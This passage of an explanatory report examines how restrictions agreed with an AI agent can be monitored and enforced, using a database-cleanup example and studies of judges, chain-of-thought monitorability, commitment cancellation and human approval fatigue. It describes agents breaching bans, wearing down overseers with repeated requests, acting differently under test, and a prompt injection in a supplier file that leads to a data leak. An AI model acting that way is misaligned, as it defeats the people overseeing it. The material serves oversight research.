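A judge can be useful even if four out of five of its flags are wrong, because the teammate can read 24 flagged actions more easily than all 1,000. But a single flag is not enough reason to cut off an agent's access permanently. The judge also misses some breaches, and if its errors are independent, it has only a 59% chance of catching all five.

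Real judges can be much worse than 90%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The log did not support 63 of those claims, but the model had accepted 37 of the 63. Its agreement with the human coding was 0.185 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Tang and colleagues' checker did far better, with a kappa of 0.70. A company can't assume either result for its own judge, so somebody should label a few hundred actions by hand and measure how often the judge is wrong in each direction.

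Checking the actions where a breach could do the most damage also helps. If only 40 of the 1,000 actions export data or change settings, the teammate can read all 40. That would probably catch an agent switching the live software to a copy, which a random sample of 40 actions would miss 96% of the time.

### Restrictions on reasons

Suppose the teammate asks the agent not to pick records just because they're quicker to delete. The log shows that the agent deleted the orders from 2019 before those from 2018. It may have done so because a single command could remove the 2019 orders in one block, or because somebody in accounts was still using the 2018 orders. The deletions are the same in both cases, so even a perfect log can't show whether the agent kept the agreement.

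The teammate can ask the agent why, but the answer is another self-report that the teammate can't check against the log. Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. A line such as "the 2019 block is faster, so I'll start there" is good evidence of a breach. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence of compliance, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

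This evidence is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from measures it calls imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

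An experiment can sometimes reveal more than the agent's reasoning does. The company could run the agent many times on a test copy of the database, with the 2019 orders in one block in half the runs and scattered in the other half. If the agent deletes them first mainly when they are in one block, speed probably affects its choice. This would show how the agent tends to behave, but not why it chose as it did that day. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

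It is usually easier to replace the restriction with one that the teammate can check in a log. "Delete the oldest records first" doesn't allow the agent to choose by speed, and the order of the deletions shows whether it complied. If the teammate worries that customers' complaints will influence what the agent deletes, they can forbid it to open the complaints table. Both replacements are stricter than the originals. An agent that must delete the oldest records first can't leave the 2018 orders until accounts has finished with them, unless it asks the teammate for an exception.

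## Who may change or cancel the agreement?

Suppose the database log shows that the agent deleted customer records at 12:40, before the teammate had checked the backup. Five minutes earlier, a second colleague had written in the same chat, "Go ahead with production, we need this done by two." Whether the deletion was a breach depends on whether the colleague had the power to lift the ban, which can't be determined from the log.

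### Six operations on a commitment

In 1999, Singh described what can happen to a commitment and who may make it happen. In the database job, the context group is the company.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | In the database job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins | Debtor | The agent agrees to the ban |
| Discharge | The debtor does what it promised | Debtor | The agent stays off production until the check |
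| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | Debtor, if the group's policy allows it | The agent announces that it will no longer wait |
| Release | The debtor is free, and the commitment counts as neither kept nor broken | Creditor or context group | The teammate lifts the ban |
| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | New debtor or context group | A sub-agent takes over the cleanup |
| Assign | Another party becomes the creditor | Creditor, if authorised, or context group | The teammate hands the matter to the night engineer |

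The second colleague has none of these roles. Their message would lift the ban only if the teammate had assigned the commitment to them or the company had authorised them to release the agent. Seniority matters only if the company's rules provide for it.

Singh wanted agents to be able to revoke commitments, because they sometimes can't keep them, but not at will, because then nobody could rely on the commitments. Cancellation policies can range from never letting the debtor cancel to letting it cancel whenever it likes. A policy between these might let it cancel one commitment only after another has been cancelled. For the ban on production writes, the company would probably forbid the agent to cancel and leave any change to the teammate. The agent's promise to send a list of tables could have a looser policy, such as letting it cancel with a short explanation.

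If delegating a ban on writing to production moved the ban entirely to the sub-agent, the first agent would be free to write there. In Singh's lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), the original debtor remains ultimately responsible after a delegation. For a ban, it is safer still to bind both agents, as OpenAI's Model Spec does with sub-agents.

### What models do when somebody else speaks up

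*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tests whether models respect these roles. In the study, "standing" is the power to release a commitment. The creditor has standing, as does anyone the creditor or the company's policy has authorised.

The researchers simulated a company chat with scripted staff and no human participants. In each episode, a team member asks the shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering equipment when a quote arrives. The chat already includes the assistant's promise to do it, worded the same way every time. Somebody then cancels the request, and the condition comes true one or twenty steps later. The assistant can act, check facts, write to anyone or wait. If it asks the person it made the promise to, that person answers truthfully.

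The creditor or the creditor's deputy can cancel the promise, but a peer, a manager or a bot cannot. If a peer reports that the creditor has cancelled, the assistant should ask the creditor. Anyone may supply a fact, such as that the supplier has closed, but the assistant should check it. So if the second colleague says "Go ahead", the ban still holds. If the colleague says "She says you can start", the assistant should ask the teammate, and if the colleague says "The backup's fine", it should check the backup.

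The researchers reserved 1,080 of the full design's 1,440 episodes for the reported results. In half of them, a paragraph of company policy explained who may cancel a request. The table gives percentages without the policy and then with it.

| Model | Acted despite a valid release | Dropped a promise on an invalid one, without asking | Obeyed a bystander's reinstatement | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
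| Qwen3.5 9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 94 → 89 | 32 → 44 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 100 → 94 | 36 → 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 67 → 44 | 25 → 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 72 → 44 | 29 → 49 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 72 → 11 | 35 → 63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 8 → 0 | 50 → 81 |

The smaller models often kept promises that the creditor had cancelled. They typically acknowledged the cancellation, then carried out the task anyway when the condition came true a few turns later. Larger models seldom did this, but they dropped promises too readily. When a peer cancelled a promise directly, Qwen3.8 27B dropped it in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When peers only hinted at a cancellation or reported one second-hand, GPT-6.1 Sol usually asked the creditor first, but it never asked when the report came from the creditor's manager.

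Agents dropped some promises because they forgot them. Llama dropped 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, so its 61% in the third column is not evidence that it deferred to the speaker.

In the reinstatement episodes, the creditor cancelled and a peer then told the assistant to go ahead anyway. Nearly every model obeyed the peer, and Qwen3.5 9B acted immediately in 83% of runs, before the original condition had been met. These episodes are the closest match to the colleague in the database chat, because a bystander prompts an action that the creditor has ruled out.

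The researchers then tried supplying different information, without the policy. The results for two models show why the two kinds of error need different remedies:

| Information supplied | Gemma: acted despite release | Gemma: dropped on invalid release | Luna: acted despite release | Luna: dropped on invalid release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 19% | 21% | 58% |
| The rule, in two sentences | 46% | 13% | 33% | 55% |
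| Who the creditor is | 74% | 3% | 37% | 19% |
| Who the creditor is, and whether the promise still stands | 32% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

Stating the rule helped the larger models most, cutting invalid releases from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 28% to 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Naming the creditor helped more, but it made Gemma and Luna act on released commitments more often, probably because the record still listed a commitment as open after the creditor had released it. Stating the current status was the only one of these additions that substantially reduced that error, and it did not help Llama.

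A real assistant has nobody to supply a perfect record, so the researchers had five of the models keep their own ledger. With it, Gemma acted on released promises in 4% of runs instead of 53%. But without the policy, the models also recorded invalid releases in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs and then dropped the promises. The ledger and the policy worked best together, raising Luna's fully correct responses to 83%, compared with 49% for the policy alone. When the two smallest non-Llama models were allowed to reason before answering, they kept better track of cancellations, but without the policy they deferred more to whoever had spoken last. Using a larger model had a similar effect.

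The researchers acknowledge that the workplace was artificial and in English only, that nobody but the creditor replied, and that most results come from one run per episode with reasoning off. One of the eight tasks was also faulty because the request left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, but the main findings held without it. For restrictions, a bigger limitation is that every promise in the study was a promise to act. Dropping one meant that nobody ordered the equipment, whereas an agent that dropped the ban on production writes could delete records. Models may be more careful when the stakes are higher, but the study can't show whether they are.

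### When the agent learns that the deal is worse than it thought

The agent may also want to change the agreement itself. At one o'clock it might discover that staying off production will make the job take six hours instead of two. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, ask what an agent owes in such a case. (This is again Satinder Singh.)

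They start from the fact that an agent controls its actions but not always their results. In their example, a robot promises to open a gate for a person by flicking a switch that works 70% of the time. A robot that promised a 70% chance and flicked the switch once has kept its word even if the gate stays shut. More generally, let $\Pi_\xi$ be all the plans that would have met commitment $\xi$ with the promised probability, judged from the moment the agent made it. The agent may choose whichever of these plans has the highest value $V$ for it:

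$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\xi}V(\pi).$$

When the agent learns of new costs, it may recalculate $V$ and switch plans, but the new plan must also belong to $\Pi_\xi$ and fit what the agent has already done. New costs are therefore never grounds for breaking the promise, because they don't affect what the agent is able to do. The database agent can look for a faster way to clear the archive, but it still has to leave production alone.

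This can be expensive. In another version of the example, the switch always works, but there is a 50% chance of a crowd around it, which the robot discovers on the way. Reaching the switch is worth about 1 to the robot without a crowd and −5 with one, while turning back is worth −0.8. The open gate is worth 3 to the person. If the robot has promised to open the gate whatever happens, the two of them together get 4 without a crowd and −2 with one, an average of 1. If it has promised only a 50% chance, it can turn back when it sees the crowd, and the average rises to

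$$\tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(-0.8)=1.6.$$

The robot has to ask for this leeway when it makes the promise. It can't claim it on seeing the crowd.

Durfee and Singh have no complete answer for an agent that discovers it was wrong about how the world works. Suppose the database agent planned to run a cleanup script it thought was harmless, then learns that the script writes to production. The plan kept the promise as far as the agent knew at midday, but carrying on would now break it. Requiring the agent to find a new plan that keeps the promise seems right, but sometimes no such plan exists, and letting the agent change course freely would make the promise meaningless. A ban avoids most of this difficulty because the agent can nearly always comply by stopping, whereas stopping would not fulfill a promise to finish by five.

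Judging an agent by its plan is fair when the agent tried to deliver something and failed through bad luck, but an accidental write to production is still a breach.

### Why others find a ban hard to plan around

A ban is a promise to maintain something, here the current state of the production tables. *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) shows that whoever relies on such a promise faces a problem that doesn't arise with promises to achieve something. The agent making the promise faces almost the same planning problem in both cases.

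Their example is a corridor with positions 0 to 14. A walker starts at 5, has 15 steps, and earns a point for each step it spends at either end. A gate blocks the way to position 0 when shut. The walker can earn 10 points by going left if the gate stays open, but only 6, by going right, if it stays shut.

First suppose the gate is shut and somebody promises to open it by step 9. The cautious walker assumes it won't open any earlier, so it goes right and earns 6 points. If the gate opens at step 4, the walker has missed a chance to earn 10, but it still earns the 6 it planned on. Under the paper's assumptions, its loss can't exceed the difference between what it could earn with the gate always open and with the gate always shut.

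Now suppose the gate starts open and the promise is about the probability that it will stay open until step 7. In the paper's extreme case, the promised probability is zero, so the cautious walker expects the gate to shut immediately and steps right. When it sees the gate still open, it assumes the gate will stay open until step 7 and turns round. The gate shuts at step 6, just as the walker reaches it, too late for the walker to get to the other end. The walker earns nothing, though it would have earned 6 points by ignoring the gate.

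Assuming that the promise will fail at once therefore underestimates the possible harm, because a failure does the most damage just before somebody benefits from the promise. If the teammate spends 40 minutes comparing the backup with the production tables, a write in the first minute wastes little work, but a write in the thirty-ninth may force them to start again.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues reduced such losses considerably by having the promise specify probabilities at several times instead of one. This helped much less with promises to achieve something, and it left the agent less freedom to change its plans. A simple version for the database is to require notice, such as ten minutes, before any production write, even after somebody has lifted the ban. This gives the teammate time to object or to finish the comparison.

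### Paying to withdraw

If the robot turns back when it meets the crowd, it saves 4.2 and the person loses 3. Both would accept a deal in which the robot pays the person, say, 3.5 and leaves the gate shut. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes contracts that include this option from the start, letting either side withdraw at any time by paying the other a set amount.

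The alternative is to write a contingency clause for every event that might matter, which models rarely do unprompted. Sandholm and Lesser think such clauses have limited use even for careful negotiators. The parties may not foresee an event, the possible combinations of events multiply quickly, and if only one side can see what happened, it may lie about it. A price for withdrawal avoids these problems because nobody has to give or prove a reason.

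In their example, a buyer wants a job done. Without a contract, it would have to pay somebody else between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, or 50 on average. The supplier could earn between 0 and 110 elsewhere, or 55 on average. No binding price suits both, because the buyer won't pay more than 50 and the supplier won't accept less than 55.

They can agree on 52.5 if the buyer may withdraw for 30 and the supplier for 20. Suppose each learns its own alternative and the supplier decides first. The buyer withdraws if its alternative costs less than 22.5, which happens 22.5% of the time. The supplier withdraws if its alternative $x$, minus the penalty, is better than waiting to see what the buyer does:

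$$x-20>0.225(x+30)+0.775\times 52.5,$$

which means $x$ above about 87. The buyer's expected cost is then about 45.8 instead of 50, and the supplier's expected income about 61.7 instead of 55. The contract makes both better off because each can take an unusually good alternative.

The example also has a flaw that Sandholm and Lesser analyse. A supplier with an alternative worth 80 would have 60 after paying the penalty, more than the contract price of 52.5. But it keeps the contract, hoping that the buyer will withdraw first and pay it 30. Some contracts therefore survive even when ending them would increase the two sides' combined payoff.

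Fixed compensation for breaking a term is suitable when money or computing time can make up for the loss. For example, if the database agent has promised another team a server at three o'clock, it could keep the server for an extra hour and give up some of its own computing budget in return. Compensation does not suit the ban on production writes, because neither money nor computing time can make up for breaking it.

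### Leaving room for change without leaving a way out

An agent that can renegotiate its restrictions at any time may eventually persuade a teammate to lift them. Suppose a busy teammate mistakenly approves 5% of bad requests. If the agent makes ten such requests and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$. The company could reduce this risk by having the agent ask again only when it has new information.

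A complete ban on renegotiation would also be harmful, because the agent could not ask for an exception even to repair production data that a faulty program was corrupting. Van Dyne (2003), in *Negotiated Decommitment in a Collaborative Agent Environment*, found that a team of software agents using radars to track moving targets performed better overall when an agent could drop an agreed task for a more important one after negotiating with the agents this would affect. These agents shared a goal, so they had no motive to exaggerate the need for a change.

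If changes require approval from the teammate who was originally promised the restriction, as OpenAI's Model Spec requires for widening a scope, neither the second colleague nor the agent can lift the restriction alone. This rule is less effective when that teammate also wants to drop the restriction. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) makes the same point about firms that take on debt to commit themselves to competing aggressively, because the debt commits a firm less if it and its lender can later agree to change the terms. At ten to five, the teammate and the agent may both want to finish the job without checking the backup. The customers whose records are at risk have no say, so the company may want a second person to approve any exception that could cause permanent damage.

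The creditor may also be unreachable. An expiry time prevents the agreement from lasting indefinitely, but if the ban itself expires at five, an agent that wants to write to production only has to wait. The Model Spec's shutdown timer avoids this by ending the agent's authority to work rather than the ban.

Pausing by default is similar, but takes effect as soon as there is a doubt. It is the best choice when waiting does little harm and a mistake can't be undone, as with deleting old records. It is a poor choice when a faulty program is corrupting data, and it can also cause a deadlock. *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) describes a merchant who will send goods only after payment and a customer who will pay only after delivery. Similarly, the agent might wait for the backup check while the teammate waits for the agent to report that it has finished. A pause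 therefore needs a message to somebody who can end it.

When an agent pauses its work, any ban it agreed to should stay in force. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which a party can suspend a commitment and later reactivate it. Suspending a promise to deliver a report only delays the report, but suspending a ban would let the agent do what the ban forbids.

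For the database, three rules work best together. Anyone on the team can tell the agent to stop, because an unnecessary stop only wastes time. Only the teammate, or a deputy the teammate has named for emergencies, can lift the ban. If neither replies by five, the agent's authority lapses. A careless colleague could then delay the cleanup but not start a deletion.

The teammate may also need to restore the ban after lifting it, for example if they discover at two o'clock that the backup is faulty. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that notices and status tools helped agents respect withdrawals of authority, but that a withdrawal can come after the agent's last status check. The database must therefore check the agent's permission at each write. That check may still come too late for a command already under way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that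 withdrawing an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. The teammate would then have to stop the running deletion in the database itself.

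## How do people act on an agent's promise?

If only the teammate can lift the ban on production writes, the ban depends on the teammate understanding what they are approving, noticing a breach and responding to it. Economists have used games to study how people treat a partner that makes promises, and most of the evidence on approvals comes from coding assistants. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, these studies had human participants.

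### A prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Every round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average, and each person played seven games.

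Most participants played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI. One group couldn't chat with it, another chatted once before each game, and a third chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round. The table shows how often people cooperated and which strategies best fit their choices. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, while a grim trigger defects in every round after a defection. Two other strategies that react to defection make up the rest.

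| Partner and chat | People | Cooperated | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 40% |
| AI, one chat per game | 72 | 84% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 2% |
| AI, chat every round | 54 | 85% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| Human, chat every round | 54 | 76% | 15% | 40% | 28% | 5% |

A single chat accounted for nearly all of the increase, and chatting every round added less than one percentage point. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment with human partners, chatting every round added about 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that GPT-5.2 was so predictable that there was little left for further conversation to fix. It opened almost every game by cooperating and rarely defected first. A teammate may likewise need only one clear exchange with the database agent, provided the agent then does what it said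 it would.

The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham. Location is unlikely to explain a 35-point difference, but it could explain some of the 8-point difference between AI and human partners. The smaller difference was also borderline statistically significant, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

### Would people punish a breach?

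For control, people's strategies matter more than how often they cooperated. Suppose an agent that cares only about its own points has promised to cooperate. Over five rounds, keeping the promise earns it 150 points. If it defects throughout against someone who retaliates for good, it gets 37 points once and 17 points four times, or 105. Against someone who always cooperates, it gets 185. If a share $s$ of people retaliate and the rest never do, defecting pays on average when

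$$105s+185(1-s)>150,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s<0.44.$$

An agreement that relies on people to punish breaches therefore fails against such an agent if too few of them do. The experiment doesn't show whether the rate at which people punish breaches is above or below 44%. With chat every round, strategies that retaliate in some form fit about 54% of people playing the AI. But in the same group, people did not punish the AI's defections at all in 67.9% of cases.

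Both figures rest on few breakdowns. Anwar and Georgalos caution that most of these strategies look identical until somebody defects, and in the two groups that chatted with the AI, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. Somebody who would have retaliated at once may therefore appear in the table as an unconditional cooperator. When cooperation broke down in the group that chatted every round, the person had defected first 95% of the time, so the AI could have defected first in only about six of that group's 378 games. The 67.9% must therefore either come from a handful of cases or mostly count people who accepted the AI's retaliation after defecting themselves, rather than people who forgave a betrayal.

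Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that participants kept their promises but often bluffed when they made threats. Their figures, however, combine the people's statements with the AI's. Players followed through on 94% to 98% of promises to cooperate if the other did, but on only 50% of 108 threats to punish. With chat every round, only 1.6% of the people's 849 statements (about 14) contained a threat, so the AI must have made most of the 108. It also made most of the conditional promises. The percentages are therefore better evidence about GPT-5.2 than about people.

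When people could talk to the AI before every round, they almost never told it what they would do if it defected. A teammate who has just agreed a ban with the database agent will probably not mention a penalty either, and may not impose one if the agent breaks the ban. The company can avoid depending on the teammate for this by having the monitor suspend the agent's access as soon as it detects a forbidden write, and requiring a second person to restore it.

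### Promises and apologies from a machine

Earlier experiments gave reason to expect that people would cooperate less with an AI than with another person. In a study by Karpus and colleagues (2021), cited by Anwar and Georgalos, participants expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. A teammate with the same attitude might put off the backup check more readily when only an agent is waiting for it. Crandall and colleagues (2018) found that even scripted messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, raising it to about the level seen between people. The new experiment is consistent with this, since people who could chat cooperated with the AI at least as much as with each other. But it had no group of people who played each other without chat, so it can't show whether chat removed a reluctance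 to cooperate with machines or whether people had no such reluctance in the first place.

People may discount what a machine promises. In a 2023 experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, AI-written promises were more frequent than human ones, but people believed each one less, and overall trust was about the same. If an assistant makes promises often, people could therefore find one like "I won't write to production" less convincing.

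It is less clear how people respond when an AI breaks its word and then apologises or explains. We can't tell from the experiment, because GPT-5.2 rarely broke its word and each game began with a fresh copy of it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites studies in which people who noticed an AI's errors lost trust in it and sometimes stopped using it, but those errors were not broken promises. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that people felt less heard by a reply once they learned that an AI wrote it, which suggests that an AI's apology may be less effective than a person's.

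There is good reason for that scepticism, because an apology binds the agent no more than the promise did, and the next session may start without any trace of it. After a breach, the teammate should look for a change such as a narrower permission or a restriction that the software now stores outside the conversation.

### How carefully people read requests

An agreement also depends on the person's consent, which means little if they approved the terms without reading them. Researchers have mostly measured this for single actions, where an agent asks permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97% for such requests in the company's coding agent. This rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

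A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The company published these results to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and people guarding their own data might do better. Some of the decline may also come from a change in who was being tested, since people who approve without reading get through more requests and so make up more of the later answers. Even so, a teammate who has answered 50 harmless questions from the database agent can't be relied on to notice if the next one is harmful.

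People describe their own habits more favorably, but their accounts support the same conclusion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee asks the agent "why do you want to delete this?" and, if the answer is good, prefers to delete it personally.

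Some people respond to the interruptions by granting more permission than the agent asked for. Of 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully. The researchers then tried an interface that limited each standing permission to a specific boundary. People granted standing permissions 3.5 times as often, but each one covered less. The database agent could similarly offer "always allow writes to the log table" instead of "always allow database commands".

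People may not notice that they are paying less attention. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 AI users could describe having checked less, but did not always recognise it at the time. Watching an agent closely is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate a screen, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

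People seem to rely less on approving each step as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study of Claude Code users found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave it more freedom over time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise reversible work, but not the deletion of production records.

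### What the request leaves out

A careful reader can still approve a breach if the request doesn't show why it is one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything. A request to run the database agent's cleanup script would also show the command but not its effects.

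Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using restrictions that a user stated at the start of a job. In their example, the user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the breach.

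Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. They saw one of four displays:

| What the person saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
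| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last display showed people that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but left them to decide whether that was allowed. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain, because the range of plausible differences includes zero. The two fuller displays had a much larger advantage over the short description, but people using them took at least twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

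Real users would probably miss more forbidden requests than the volunteers did. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, which would make people suspicious, whereas a database agent might make one forbidden request in a hundred. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. When the breach depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either of the fuller displays.

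People can also weaken a restriction by agreeing only that the agent should ask before acting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group approved or refused each action. Another first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

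The rule-writers chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it in 67% of cases, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. For the timesheet, the figures were 59% and 35%. Part of the difference could arise because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests, so more permissive people answered them. But the rule-writers still stopped fewer of the seven actions overall, about 40% compared with 60%, even counting those their "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, so the exact gap is uncertain.

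"Ask me before you touch production" is a much weaker agreement than "no production writes until I've checked the backup", because the first leaves the decision to a moment when the teammate may be busy and the agent is waiting to continue.

### Approving a plan

People examine plans more critically than single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. A user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different result, but the rejection suggests that they looked at the plan.

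Several research systems let people edit an agent's plan as well as accept or reject it. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a shared document where a person and an agent can alternate between planning and carrying out steps. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), twelve people tried a similar system. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and many found that the agent followed the edited plan faithfully. They also changed plans while the agent was working, but it sometimes ignored the changes. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan they had just asked for. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action, which would let them propose different terms.

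People who can edit an agent's plan may still be unable to tell whether it is good. He et al. had 248 people use an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. They scored whether people's trust matched the quality of the plan, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was between 0.75 and 0.97 for good plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 for flawed ones, all of which were for high-risk tasks. People mostly trusted whatever plan they saw, and involving them in the planning didn't improve the match between trust and quality.

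Editing helped with the worst plan but damaged the best ones. The worst plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. On the three tasks where the plan was perfect, editing lowered its average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

A sound plan can also fail when the agent carries it out. In one travel task, the plan was correct but the assistant usually picked the wrong itinerary. When people could correct individual actions, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, so most people still missed the mistake.

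The database agent might propose "clear the archive, then tidy up production once the backup is checked". The teammate could easily approve this without realising that "tidy up" means both deleting customer records and changing a setting in the live software. They should ask the agent to list these as separate steps and to repeat the ban beside any step that involves production. The agent can then clear the archive without further questions, so the teammate can focus on the steps that could destroy something.

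## When does a negotiated restriction beat a fixed rule?

The teammate can spend a few minutes agreeing on terms with the agent before every database cleanup, or the company can write a rule once and let the permission system apply it. Negotiating is worth the time if the two of them learn something during the job that the rule's author could not have known, and if the agent then acts on it. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same choice in dealings between people, and one of their models is simple enough to work through with numbers.

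### What a fixed rule saves

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required. Rules typically take more work to create, but standards take more work to apply because every driver and every judge has to work out what "reasonable" means.

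A fixed rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation keeps coming back. If writing and testing a permission rule takes three hours and agreeing on the same limit in chat takes five minutes, the rule saves time from the 37th job onward. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

A negotiated restriction resembles a standard such as "drive reasonably", except that the parties settle what it forbids after the job has started but before the agent acts. The agent therefore knows what it may not do, whereas a driver has to guess what counts as reasonable. But the parties have to negotiate again on every job.

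Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A fixed rule can be elaborate ("no production writes unless a backup from the past 24 hours has passed a restore test"), while an agreement can be as crude as "stay off production". Comparing a careless rule with a careful agreement therefore partly measures the difference in care.

Fixed rules have two further advantages for control. An agent can't get an exception to a permission setting by asking repeatedly, as it can with a busy teammate. An auditor can also use one program to check a hundred jobs against the same rule, whereas negotiated agreements might each need a slightly different check.

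### What a fixed rule leaves out

Whoever writes a rule has to imagine the situations it will apply to. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying an AI system's goals to writing a contract, and economists consider complete contracts practically impossible. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you \$200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People may also foresee an event but find it too expensive to write terms for it, or know that no court could verify whether it had occurred.

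Sometimes the parties leave a gap in their agreement on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this planned renegotiation, and it is the best argument for agreeing on restrictions mid-task. When the company configured the agent last month, nobody could have known that today's backup would still be unchecked at midday.

Implied terms can also fill a gap without negotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays for carrying boxes across a room and says nothing about the vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks round it because law and custom add an implied term about breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. An agent that could work out implied terms as the worker does would need fewer explicit restrictions, whether negotiated or fixed.

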